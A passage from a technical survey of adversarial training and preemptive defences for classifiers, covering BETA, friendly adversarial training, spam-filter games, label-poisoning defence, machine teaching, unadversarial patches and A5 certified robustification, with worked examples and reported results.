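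$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\ne y}\; M_j(\delta)$$

By their Proposition 1, any exact solution of this inner problem also maximises the classification error. If the largest gap is positive, the change that produces it causes an error. If it is zero or negative, no change within the budget can score a wrong class above the correct one. In the ten-class example, with logarithms of the probabilities as scores, the gap is about −0.10 for the harmless output and +0.04 for the error, so the attacker now picks the error.

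The proposition holds for any classifier, but it needs the exact maximum, which gradient ascent may not find in a neural network. Any positive gap the attacker finds proves that an error exists, but a negative gap after an imperfect search does not rule one out.

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can fail to cause an error that its budget allows. Suppose a classifier reads two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and gives its three classes scores of −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input (0, −1) belongs to the first class and has scores of 1, 0 and 0. With a Euclidean budget of 0.8, the attacker who maximises cross-entropy moves the input to (0, −0.2). This lowers the true class's score to 0.2, but the other two scores stay at 0, so the classifier is still correct. An attacker who maximises the gap between a wrong class's score and the true class's score concentrates on one wrong class. It moves the input to about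 (0.57, −0.43), where the classifier chooses the third class because it scores 0.57 and the true class scores 0.43.

Robey and colleagues call their algorithm BETA, for "best targeted attack". One round of training with it goes as follows:

1. For each wrong class, start a separate change within the budget.
2. Move each change uphill on its own gap with an ordinary optimiser such as RMSprop, pulling it back whenever it leaves the budget.
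3. After a fixed number of steps, keep the change with the largest gap and discard the rest.
4. Update the model by one gradient step on the cross-entropy at that change.

With ten classes, each example needs nine searches where PGD needs one, and Robey and colleagues acknowledge that training takes much more computation. They also propose a smoothed version that trains on all nine changes and gives more weight to those with larger gaps.

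The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-18, a fairly small network. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. "Best" is the checkpoint that did best on held-out data during training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, best | Under BETA, best | Under APGD, best | Under APGD, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
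| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 44.3% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 44.8% | 45.0% | 42.9% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.5% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 46.9% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA is more accurate than PGD on clean images but no more robust under APGD. Its main advantage is that it avoided robust overfitting, so its accuracy under attack had barely fallen by the end of training. A defender who saves the best checkpoint gets most of that benefit from PGD with less computation.

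BETA did better as a test than as a training method. Against nine leading models from RobustBench, its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster on average. But a targeted version of APGD, which like BETA attacks particular wrong classes, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. Gowal and colleagues reported in 2019 that attacking several classes in turn gives better estimates, so BETA's accurate estimates may be due more to the targeting than to the new formulation.

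Those leading models classified between 63% and 71% of test images correctly under BETA, compared with 46.9% for the best network in the table. They are much larger, and some trained on generated images, so the comparison is weak evidence about BETA itself. It does suggest that size and data have so far mattered more than the attacker's objective.

The defender's half of the formulation also has a theoretical gap. A low upper bound keeps the error low, but the classifier that minimises the bound need not be the one that minimises the error. Robey and colleagues cite two papers claiming that no convex surrogate has the same minimiser as the error for linear models under attack, and a third that disputes this. They leave the question open for BETA.

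### Friendly adversarial training

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) raises a different objection to the highest-loss point, that it may be too hard to learn from. PGD often pushes an example across the decision boundary in a few steps and then keeps moving it until it lies among clean examples of another class. The defender then has to fit both the moved example and the clean ones around it, even though their labels differ. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, birds and deer, 20 steps of PGD badly mixed the internal representations of the two classes, while stopping at the first error kept them mostly apart.

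Their attacker must still cause an error, but it chooses the error with the lowest loss:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)-\min_{j}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),j)\;\ge\;\rho$$

The constraint requires the model's loss for the true label to exceed its loss for some other label by at least ρ, a small positive number. With cross-entropy, this difference is the score gap that BETA's attacker maximises. The friendly attacker needs a gap of only ρ.

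In practice, Zhang and colleagues run PGD for up to K steps. Once the model errs, they allow τ more steps and then stop. If it never errs, they use the last point. Setting τ equal to K gives ordinary PGD, and τ times the step size plays the role of ρ. The search climbs the loss and stops early instead of solving a minimisation problem, so it returns an error near the start of its path, and a milder one may exist in another direction. It can also miss errors altogether. In the three-class example, the path of steepest ascent runs straight from (0, −1) to (0, −0.2) and meets no error, so early stopping doesn't fix the weakness that BETA addresses.

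Stopping early saves computation, unlike BETA's nine searches. It also makes the training examples harder without a preset schedule, because PGD needs more steps to produce an error as the model becomes more robust.

Zhang and colleagues justify the method with an upper bound on the robust risk. Their Theorem 1 holds for any non-negative surrogate that is never below the error:

$$R(\theta)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell^*\big],\qquad \ell^*=\begin{cases}\text{lowest loss among errors}+\rho & \text{if the model errs at the chosen point}\\ \text{highest loss within the budget} & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

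One can check the bound input by input. If some permitted change causes an error, the friendly attacker picks such a change, and the surrogate loss is at least 1. If no change causes an error, the input adds nothing to the robust risk, and the surrogate loss can't be negative. Averaging over inputs gives the bound. This argument doesn't use the clean loss or the added ρ, so both only loosen the bound. The basic training algorithm leaves out the clean loss.

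The same argument works for any attacker that always finds an error when one exists. On such an input, the lowest-loss error gives the tightest bound, as the three-class example shows when ρ is 0.1:

| Inner player's goal | New input | Scores | Answer | Cross-entropy, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | Right | 0.80 |
| Highest loss (min-max) | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | Right | 1.40 |
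| Largest gap (BETA) | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | Wrong | 1.33 |
| Lowest loss among errors (friendly) | (0.68, −0.58) | 0.58, −0.68, 0.68 | Wrong | 1.26 |
| Lowest loss overall (min-min) | (0, −1.8) | 1.8, 0, 0 | Right | 0.41 |

An attacker can cause an error on this input, so its robust error is 1. The min-max, BETA and friendly losses are all at least 1, but the min-min loss is below 1. Without the constraint that the attack must cause an error, even the full bound can fail. For example, an attacker can fool the earlier linear classifier with weights (0, 6) at ε = 0.2, so the robust error is 1. But the clean hinge loss is 0.4 and the lowest loss within the budget is 0, so the bound's two terms add up to only 0.4. With the constraint, the lowest-loss error has a hinge loss of just over 1, and the bound holds.

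An incomplete search can also break the bound. If the search stalls at a point the model classifies correctly with low loss, while an error exists elsewhere within the budget, the sum may again fall below 1. The theorem therefore supports the constrained problem, but it supports early-stopped PGD only to the extent that PGD finds the errors that exist.

Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies for large networks on CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8/255. They took the figures for the standard versions from earlier papers.

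| Training method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% |
| Standard TRADES | About 8/255 | 84.9% | 56.6% |
| Friendly TRADES | 8/255 | 86.6% | 56.0% |
| Friendly TRADES | 16/255 | 84.4% | 57.1% |

At the same perturbation budget, friendly training raises clean accuracy by about two points with little or no loss of robustness. It also works at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training failed at budgets much above 15/255, while friendly training with a small τ still worked, and the larger budget raised its accuracy under PGD. The advantage over TRADES disappears under an attack by Carlini and Wagner that targets the gap between scores, where all three TRADES versions reach between 54.3% and 54.5% accuracy.

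Zhang and colleagues' experiments with τ suggest a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary data, although they say robustness is possible without one. Taking more steps after the first error lowered clean accuracy, while robustness rose and then levelled off. Their clean accuracy of 89.3% is still well below the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues' network reached without attacks. They tested with FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, not AutoAttack, and Robey and colleagues left friendly training out of their later comparison.

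### Spam filters and an attacker who breaks ties

BETA and friendly training both give the attacker a small budget around each image. Benfield and colleagues drop the budget and let the attacker write new messages. The defender commits to a spam filter with weights w. The attacker then picks settings a, which determine how often each of 1,000 common words appears in the spam it generates. Let F be the defender's loss on the existing and generated messages together, and let h be the attacker's loss, which is low when the filter takes spam for legitimate mail:

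$$\min_w\;\max_{a\in S(w)} F(w,a),\qquad S(w)=\arg\min_{a} h(w,a)$$

This is the pessimistic form, so the maximum applies only to ties among the attacker's best replies.

Benfield and colleagues prove that ties can occur, but the tied settings in their example generate the same message. The filter's loss is then also the same, so the example doesn't show that pessimism changes the answer. To solve the problem, they look for points where the relevant gradients are zero. Because the attacker's problem isn't convex, such a point may not be the attacker's best reply, let alone the most damaging one.

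The experiments are unusual because they used data from real attackers. The first trained a classifier on the earliest 2,000 of 68,338 emails sent between 1993 and 2007, then tested it on mail from later years. The second did the same with about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews from 1998 to 2014. On the emails, the method was no better than ordinary logistic regression until 2001, and usually worse, because the generated spam didn't resemble the spam of those years. It did better later, as spammers changed their writing. Some of the drift over a decade is probably ordinary change in vocabulary, so the gain may not all come from anticipating attackers.

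These experiments also tested a pessimistic model that Brückner and Scheffer proposed in 2011, in which the attacker is penalised for altering its data and so has a single best reply. Their model did better on the reviews from 2004 to 2006. On the emails from 2003 onwards and the reviews from 2007 onwards, at least one version of the new method equalled or beat it every year. This comparison favours the new method, because a defender has to choose the amount of generated spam before seeing future data. Small amounts, 5% or 7.5% of the spam in the training set, worked best, and 20% or 25% usually worked worst. Results also depended heavily on where the search started. The most reliable choice was to start from existing messages, which seems to limit the attacker somewhat as a budget would, by keeping its spam realistic.

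### Training against flipped labels

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) applies the leader-and-follower idea to poisoned training labels. A real attacker poisons the labels before training. The paper's method, FLORAL, simulates an attacker that flips labels during training, after seeing the current model, so that the defender learns not to depend on any one label.

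The model is a kernel support vector machine. It classifies a new input by a weighted vote of the training examples, in which each example votes for its own label and similar examples count for more. The weight λᵢ of example i lies between 0 and a fixed limit C. With k(xᵢ, xⱼ) for the similarity of two inputs and ỹ for the labels after flipping, the defender solves

$$\min_{\lambda}\; \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\tilde y_i\tilde y_j\,k(x_i,x_j)-\sum_i\lambda_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\lambda_i\tilde y_i=0,\quad 0\le\lambda_i\le C$$

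The attacker flips the labels of the points with the largest total weight. These points determine where the boundary goes. Bal and colleagues rejected the min-max alternative, in which the attacker maximises the hinge loss, partly because it would target points far from the boundary, which are easy to recognise as outliers.

In each round, the attacker lists the most heavily weighted examples and flips the labels of a random half of them, and the defender takes one gradient step on the new labels. Bal and colleagues prove that training stays close to an equilibrium and converges to it if it starts close enough and the steps are small enough. The proof relies on the attacker flipping the same labels everywhere near the equilibrium, which fits a fixed choice better than the random one used in the experiments. Convergence also doesn't limit how much damage a real poisoner can do.

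On a two-dimensional artificial dataset with 25% of the labels flipped, FLORAL finished with 76.8% accuracy on correctly labelled test data, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary support vector machine. A neural network trained against PGD finished with 65.5%, so training on altered inputs didn't protect it from altered labels.

The other main test used film reviews, with FLORAL as the final layer of the language model RoBERTa. With 40% of the labels flipped, the combination reached 86.4%, while RoBERTa alone peaked at 77.9%. But RoBERTa with an ordinary support vector machine as the final layer reached about 85.8%, so nearly all of the improvement came from changing the type of classifier, and the simulated attacker contributed about half a point.

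### Why none of these games is fully positive-sum

For BETA, "non-zero-sum" describes the training objectives, not the stakes. Robey and colleagues start from a zero-sum game in which each side is scored by classification errors, then replace the two sides' objectives separately so that the attacker causes as many errors as before. A fall in the defender's loss also wouldn't show that the attacker had helped. In the ten-class example, suppose the clean output is the one that gives the true class a probability of 0.11. Moving to the other output cuts the loss from 2.21 to 0.71 but turns a right answer into a wrong one.

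The friendly attacker is friendly only compared with PGD. It must cause an error if it can, so its move never improves an answer before the defender updates the model. The defender gains afterwards, by learning from a manageable mistake. Benfield and colleagues' attacker may happen to prefer messages that do the filter little harm, but under the pessimistic rule the defender cannot rely on that preference.

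FLORAL comes closest to a positive-sum game. When some labels are already wrong, the simulated attacker may flip one of them, which restores the right label if there are only two classes. Bal and colleagues report that the method repairs 25–35% of the poisoned labels this way. But the attacker chooses examples by their weight, and gains as much from corrupting a correct label as from fixing a wrong one.

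## The case for letting the defender solve the inner problem

Every inner player described in the last two sections, including the friendly one, looks for ways to make the model fail. But the sensitivity that lets a small change cause an error also means that a small change in another direction can make an error less likely. A defender who reaches the data before the attacker can therefore solve the attacker's optimisation problem with the opposite goal. Researchers have tried this with training sets, physical objects and photographs being uploaded to a website.

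### Teaching a model with two examples

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose training data for a learner when the teacher already knows which model it should end up with. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write the teacher's task as a bilevel problem. With θ* for the target model, D for the training set and |D| for the number of examples in it, the teacher solves

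$$\min_{D}\; \|\hat\theta(D)-\theta^*\|^2+\eta\,|D| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta(D)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\|\theta\|^2$$

Here η is the penalty for each example and λ is the strength of the learner's penalty on large weights. A poisoner solves the same nested problem with a harmful θ*. Its objective usually penalises the size of its changes to an existing training set instead of the number of examples, because the poisoner wants to avoid detection.

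Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1. Inputs at or above the cut-off have label 1, the rest have label 0, and the learner may choose any cut-off that fits all its examples. With n random examples, the gap between the nearest examples on either side of the true cut-off is about 1/n wide, so getting within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 examples. A learner that picks which inputs to have labelled can halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs about ten. A teacher who knows the cut-off is 0.5 needs only two: 0.4995 with label 0 and 0.5005 with label 1. For more precision, the teacher moves the two examples closer together.

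An attacker who controls the whole training set also needs only two examples. To teach a cut-off of 0.3, it can use 0.2995 with label 0 and 0.3005 with label 1. The second label is false because the true cut-off is 0.5, so a defender who checks labels would catch it. But many learners, such as a support vector machine, put the cut-off halfway between the closest examples with opposite labels. Against these, the attacker can use 0.09 with label 0 and 0.51 with label 1. Both labels are correct, and the learner still learns a cut-off of 0.3. The attack is harder if the attacker can only add to an honest training set, because honest examples between 0.3 and 0.5 contradict a cut-off of 0.3.

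The second attack works only because the attacker knows the halfway rule, and a teacher also needs to know the learner's rule. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the target is the line y = θ*x. Ordinary least squares can learn it from one point on the line, but ridge regression adds a weight penalty of strength λ, which shrinks the slope. If θ* is 2, λ is 0.5 and the teacher shows the correct point (1, 2), ridge regression learns a slope of 1.33. The teacher has to show the false point (1, 3) to get a slope of 2. A teacher that doesn't know λ can't teach the target exactly with any finite training set, but it can quiz the learner between lessons and estimate λ from the answers.

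One might ask why a defender who knows the right model would bother to teach it. Sometimes the learner belongs to somebody else, and training data is the only way to influence it. In other cases the teacher knows how the model should behave but can't write down its parameters. It can then replace the distance to θ* with the error on an evaluation set, and the problem becomes one of choosing good training data. (Carmon and colleagues' unlabelled images helped in a looser way, since nobody chose them with a particular learner's response in mind.)

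### Teaching dimension

The teaching dimension of a model is the size of the smallest training set from which a given learner reaches exactly that model. The classical version assumes a learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with its data. If a model splits the whole numbers from 1 to 10 at a cut-off of 9, its teaching dimension is 2, because the examples 8 and 9 with opposite labels rule out every other cut-off. On a continuous line the teaching dimension is infinite, because there is always a gap between the closest examples on either side of the cut-off.

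Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, extended the idea to learners that pick a single model by minimising a loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖². Their teacher can construct any input and can repeat inputs. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and τ is about 0.28.

| What the learner must get right | Ridge regression | Support vector machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights, model without an offset | 1 | ⌈λ‖w*‖²⌉ | ⌈λ‖w*‖²/τ⌉ |
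| Exact weights and offset | 2 | 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/2⌉, up to rounding | 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/(2τ)⌉, up to rounding |
| Decision boundary only, without an offset | Not applicable | 1 | 1 |
| Decision boundary only, with an offset | Not applicable | 2 | 2 |

The entry for a support vector machine without an offset has a short proof. At the learner's optimum, the pull of the examples balances the pull of the penalty, so λw* = Σ gᵢyᵢxᵢ. Each gᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 if the example's margin exceeds 1. Taking the product of both sides with w* gives

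$$\lambda\|w^*\|^2=\sum_i g_i m_i\;\le\; n$$

because no example can contribute more than 1. For the linear classifier with weights (1, 1) and λ = 1, the bound is 2, and two copies of the input (0.5, 0.5) with label +1 achieve it. The more fragile classifier with weights (0, 6) needs 36 examples.

A strong weight penalty gives the defender little protection. It increases the number of examples needed to teach extreme weights, for a poisoner as much as for a teacher. But a poisoner who controls the whole training set and only wants to move the decision boundary needs just one or two examples, however strong the penalty is.

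None of these numbers depends directly on the dimension of the input. Schmidt and colleagues' learner had to rely on random examples, and it needed more of them to be robust as the dimension grew. The results don't conflict, because the teacher already has the information that random examples would have to supply.

### Objects that are easy to recognise

A defender can also leave the model alone and change what it will see. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, consider cases where whoever designs a vision system also has some say over the objects in front of it. A drone operator, for instance, can repaint the landing pad. They keep the trained model fixed and solve the inner half of the min-min problem:

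$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$$

The set Δ contains the changes the defender can make. If Δ included changes to every pixel, the defender could write the label into the image. Salman and colleagues therefore restrict Δ to changes on the object's surface, and the pattern placed there has to work from many angles and against many backgrounds.

For a flat patch, the algorithm starts from random pixels. It pastes the patch onto a training image of the right class at a random position, size and angle, then changes the patch's pixels in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with new images until the loss stops falling. For a three-dimensional object, a renderer wraps the pattern around the object and places the result on a random background. The renderer has no usable gradient, so the algorithm substitutes a linear approximation that maps each point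 of the pattern to its position in the image.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a patch covering 5% of the image raised a standard classifier's accuracy by 26.3%. When Salman and colleagues distorted the patched images in 15 ways not used in training either the patch or the model, a patch of the same size raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points. QR codes did much worse under these distortions. Fixed patches of random noise also did much worse, even with a classifier trained to recognise them.

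The textures also helped in a flight simulator. A classifier recognised a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a lorry more often when they were patterned, in both clear and bad weather. Each was viewed from 1,000 camera positions at each of five locations. Painting the warplane white to make it more visible lowered accuracy, so better visibility alone doesn't explain the result. A simulated drone also landed faster and more reliably on a patterned pad. Outside the simulator, Salman and colleagues taped printed patches to four household objects and photographed each in 18 poses. With the patches, the classifier recognised a toy racing car in 15 poses instead of 4, and a toy warplane in 15 instead of 12. It recognised a coffee pot in three more poses and an eggnog carton in four more.

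These tests involved distortion and weather, but no attacker. The defender also has to know the correct label, since each class has its own patch. On ImageNet, the patch identified the image's class, so the higher accuracy shows how well that signal survives distortion, not that the classifier got better at recognising the object underneath. This hardly matters for a landing pad, because the designer already knows the correct label.

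### Moving an image before the attacker does

If somebody will attack the image afterwards, the defender has to plan for the reply. Moon, An and Song (2022), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, imagine a person uploading photographs to a website that labels them automatically. An attacker intercepts the photographs on the way and alters them. Because the user has each photograph first, the user's software can move it to a place where the attack will fail. Let d be the defender's change, a the attacker's, and ε_D and ε_A their budgets. The defender solves

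$$\min_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon_D}\;\max_{\|a\|\le\varepsilon_A}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+d+a),\hat y\big)$$

The user's photographs are unlabelled, so ŷ is the classifier's prediction on the original image. If that prediction is wrong, the defence still protects it. The classifier's accuracy on the original images therefore limits robust accuracy.

For the linear classifier, the worst loss has the same form as in Norton and colleagues' mixture of pessimism and optimism:

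$$\text{worst loss}=\max\Big(0,\;1-m+(\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_D)\sum_j|w_j|\Big)$$

With weights (0, 6) and both budgets at 0.2, the defender raises the margin from 0.6 to 1.8 and the attacker lowers it back to 0.6, so an attack that used to flip the answer now fails. Against this attack, any defensive budget above 0.1 keeps the answer right.

Neural networks have no such formula. Moon and colleagues run PGD from several random points around the image, average the gradients of the resulting losses, adjust the image to lower those losses, and repeat. The defender wants to keep the original answer and make it stable. A worst-case loss below ln 2 ensures both, because the network then can't predict any other class. On CIFAR-10, the highest loss PGD found was below ln 2 for 99.3% of the correctly classified test images, though PGD may have missed higher losses.

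With a budget of 8/255 for each side, this raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier under AutoAttack from 51.7% to 81.7%, and its accuracy on unattacked images stayed at 86.7%. On ImageNet, with 4/255 each, accuracy under attack rose from 27.5% to 47.1%.

Moon and colleagues also trained classifiers for images that a defender will modify. Each training step moves the image to lower the loss, runs PGD from there to raise it, and updates the model on the result. An original image may then lie close to the decision boundary, as long as its modified version doesn't. On CIFAR-10, the method raised clean accuracy to 88.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 82.9%. The linear formula suggests that the defender gives up robustness on unmodified images. When the budgets are equal, the penalty on large weights vanishes, so nothing in the training objective favours that robustness.

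These figures assume that the attacker takes the modified image for the original. Moon and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows about the defence, reconstructs the original and attacks that. This attacker never succeeded with the 8/255 budget, but that offers limited reassurance because an attack counted only if it ended within 8/255 of the original, which the attacker never sees. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so this stricter rule must explain why the informed attacker did worse than the uninformed one. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, knowing about the defence did help the attacker, lowering accuracy under AutoAttack from 89.3% to 80.8%. An adversarially trained classifier scored 71.2% when the defence didn't modify the images.

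The method also works with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The size of the majority determines a radius within which, with high statistical confidence, no attack can change that answer. Certified accuracy is the share of images whose answer is both correct and certified at a given radius. Modifying the images beforehand raised it from 55.6% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, and from 12.7% to 27.9% on ImageNet at a radius of 3.0.

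### A5 and the certificate inside the objective

Moon and colleagues computed their certificates after modifying the image. Frosio and Kautz (2023), in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, put the certificate into the defender's objective. They call their method A5, for "Adversarial Augmentation Against Adversarial Attacks", and it has three nested steps:

1. The defender adds a change d of size at most ε_D to the input.
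2. The attacker adds a further change a of size at most ε_A.
3. A bounding method computes how low and how high each class's score could go under any such attack, and turns these limits into an upper bound on the loss.

The bounding method starts from the range of values each pixel could take and carries those ranges through the network layer by layer. Write s̲ for the lowest possible score and s̄ for the highest. The defender solves

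$$\min_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon_D} E(x+d),\qquad \max_{\|a\|\le\varepsilon_A}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+d+a),y\big)\;\le\; E(x+d)=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-(\underline{s}_y-\overline{s}_j)}\Big)$$

If the lowest score of the true class exceeds the highest score of every rival, no attack within the budget can succeed. For example, suppose the true class can't score below 2 and its two rivals can't score above 1.5 and 0.5. The gaps, 0.5 and 1.5, are both positive, so the image has a certificate, and E is 0.60.

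The defender minimises an upper bound, E, on the loss under the worst attack. Without the maximum over attacks, A5 would reduce to the objective for unadversarial examples and certify nothing. E never underestimates the worst-case loss, whereas PGD can if it misses the worst attack. But E is often too high, because it combines the lowest score of the true class with the highest scores of the other classes, even when no single attack produces them all. The defender may therefore fail to certify an image on which no attack would succeed.

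Frosio and Kautz built several versions. A5/O optimises each image separately and needs its true label. A5/R trains a small network, the robustifier, which turns an image directly into a defensive change and needs true labels only during training. A5/RC trains the robustifier and the classifier together. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with the attacker limited to 8/255. The starting classifier was trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the same kind of worst-case bound.

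| Version | Label needed in use | Clean accuracy, ε_D = 8/255 | Certified accuracy, ε_D = 8/255 | Clean accuracy, ε_D = 32/255 | Certified accuracy, ε_D = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP alone (no defensive change) | No | 45.4% | 32.9% | 45.4% | 32.9% |
| A5/O | Yes | 47.6% | 40.4% | 51.9% | 49.1% |
| A5/R | No | 46.8% | 38.1% | 48.3% | 42.6% |
| A5/RC | No | 49.3% | 40.5% | 58.4% | 54.5% |

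Frosio and Kautz got their best result at the larger defensive budget, 32/255, by training A5/RC against a weaker attack of 4/255, which gave 64.7% clean and 57.2% certified accuracy. But that defensive budget is four times the attacker's, and it visibly raises the contrast and colour saturation. They also acknowledge that the comparison with CROWN-IBP is partly unfair, because CROWN-IBP on its own gives the defender no move before the attack.

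On MNIST, with the attacker and defender each allowed to change a pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, A5/R raised certified accuracy from 90.0% to 98.0%, and the best A5/RC reached 98.6%. The starting classifier was somewhat weak, as the original CROWN-IBP paper reports 93.0%.

The value of the label is clearest on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where the classifier was trained against attacks of magnitude 1/255. A5/O raised certified accuracy from 15.2% to 74.9%, while A5/RC, which works without labels, reached only 21.5%. A5/O also raised clean accuracy from 24.7% to 81.9%, a larger gain than a defence against attacks should produce on unattacked images. Frosio and Kautz found class-specific patterns in the changes, so A5/O was probably encoding the label in the image. They regard it as a research tool with no direct practical use.

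Designers of physical objects can legitimately use the label. Frosio and Kautz redesigned 62 printed characters for a text-recognition system and tested them under simulated rotation, blur and noise. At an attack budget of 0.1, changing only the shapes raised certified accuracy from 86.2% to 88.2%, and retraining the classifier as well raised it to 95.8%. The retrained classifier also misclassified slightly fewer unattacked characters than an ordinary one (0.73% compared with 0.89%).

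Without a label, the certificate for a new image can prove only that no attack within the budget will change the classifier's answer, not that the answer is right.

### What the defender must control and know

Frosio and Kautz argue that whoever moves first in this contest has a significant advantage. As a statement about the game itself, this is backwards. For any loss,

$$\min_{d}\max_{a}\;\ell(f_\theta(x+d+a),y)\;\ge\;\max_{a}\min_{d}\;\ell(f_\theta(x+d+a),y)$$

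The right-hand side describes a defender who sees the attacker's change before replying and, with an equal budget, could cancel it exactly. A real defender who acts after the attack can't do this, because they receive only the altered image and can't tell which part of it is the attack. The real advantage of acting early is that the defender still has the untouched image. That advantage disappears if the attacker can reach the camera or the defender's software. Frosio and Kautz therefore assume that the robustifier runs in a protected environment, where the attacker may know everything about it but can't interfere with it or change the image beforehand.

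A5 relaxes the need for a label when it is used, but it still needs access to the classifier, and Frosio and Kautz didn't know whether their changes would protect a different classifier. A person uploading a photograph seldom knows which model the website runs. In *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested several of these methods on classifiers that the defender had not seen. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, with a budget of 8/255 for both attacker and defender, accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.7% with A5 and 74.0% with no defence. Wang, Chang and colleagues attribute this to the small defensive budget, but that can't be the whole explanation, because A5/R improved certified accuracy at the same budget when it had trained with the classifier it was protecting.

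Moon and colleagues' method transferred better, raising average accuracy under attack from 61.0% to 73.1% across ten adversarially trained classifiers. Wang and colleagues also adapted the unadversarial objective to small pixel changes, but that version reached only 62.3%. These results seem to suggest that the defender has to include the attacker's reply in its own optimisation.

Another of their experiments complicates this. They used an adversarially trained network as a stand-in for the unknown target and computed a single step that simply lowers the stand-in's loss. This step raised one target's accuracy under PGD from 77.1% to 86.1%, and a step directly away from an attack raised it to 85.8%. So the defender can sometimes leave the inner maximisation out of its own search, but the stand-in's training must have included it. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary networks as stand-ins,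 accuracy on another robust target rose from 60.2% to only about 61%, compared with 78.7% for a robust stand-in. They explain that robust networks respond to similar changes in an image, while ordinary networks have little in common with them or with each other.

Their own defence combines the two kinds of step, averages each gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image, and takes the label from a separate, more accurate classifier. Its accuracy under attack averaged 78.3% across the ten targets, and it raised clean accuracy from 90.3% to 94.2%. Part of that gain probably comes from the more accurate classifier, whose label the defence encodes in the image. The method provides no certificate of robustness.

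The defender's changes help only if the classifier is already fairly robust. For one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues could raise accuracy under PGD only from 0.0% to 0.4%. In Frosio and Kautz's MNIST experiments on a classifier with no robust training, AutoAttack with a budget of 0.3 still succeeded on every image that A5/O or A5/R had modified. The linear classifier is misleading here because it has only one direction to defend. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network can be attacked in so many directions that one defensive change can't protect against them all.

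An attacker who has the defender's software can also use it to undo the protection. Wang and colleagues do this by applying the defence a second time and subtracting the change it makes from the defended input. With weights (0, 6) and a budget of 0.2, the defence moves the input from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3). Running it again gives (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting that change of 0.2 from (0.5, 0.3) restores the original exactly. On CIFAR-10, reversing the defence this way and then running an ordinary attack cut accuracy with their own defence from 86.3% to 76.2%, close to the 74.0% on undefended images. Accuracy with a shortened version of Moon and colleagues' method fell from 80.5% to 73.6%. The attacker needs the exact network the defender used, and guessing at a similar one didn't work. Wang and colleagues call full access unrealistic, but they advise training a private network because attackers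 can download the public ones.

A5's certificate covers only changes of up to ε_A to the modified image, so it doesn't rule out this kind of reversal. If the robustifier changed a pixel by 32/255 and ε_A is 8/255, the original photograph lies outside the certified region. An attacker who restores it exceeds the budget, even though the result looks more natural than the image the defender sent.

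## What each formulation can guarantee

A5's certificate covers only attacks within the attacker's budget. Guarantees from the other formulations are also limited, because the inner player searches only the possibilities the defender has specified, and the result holds only if the real data is among them. Even then, a low training loss means much less if the inner player minimised the loss than if it maximised it.

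### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose the inner player chooses a whole distribution of data, Q, from a set 𝒞, instead of changing one input at a time. Let P be the distribution that the model will meet in use, and let $L_Q(\theta)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters θ on data from Q. If P is in 𝒞, then for every model

$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal{C}} L_Q(\theta)\;\le\; L_P(\theta)\;\le\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{C}} L_Q(\theta)$$

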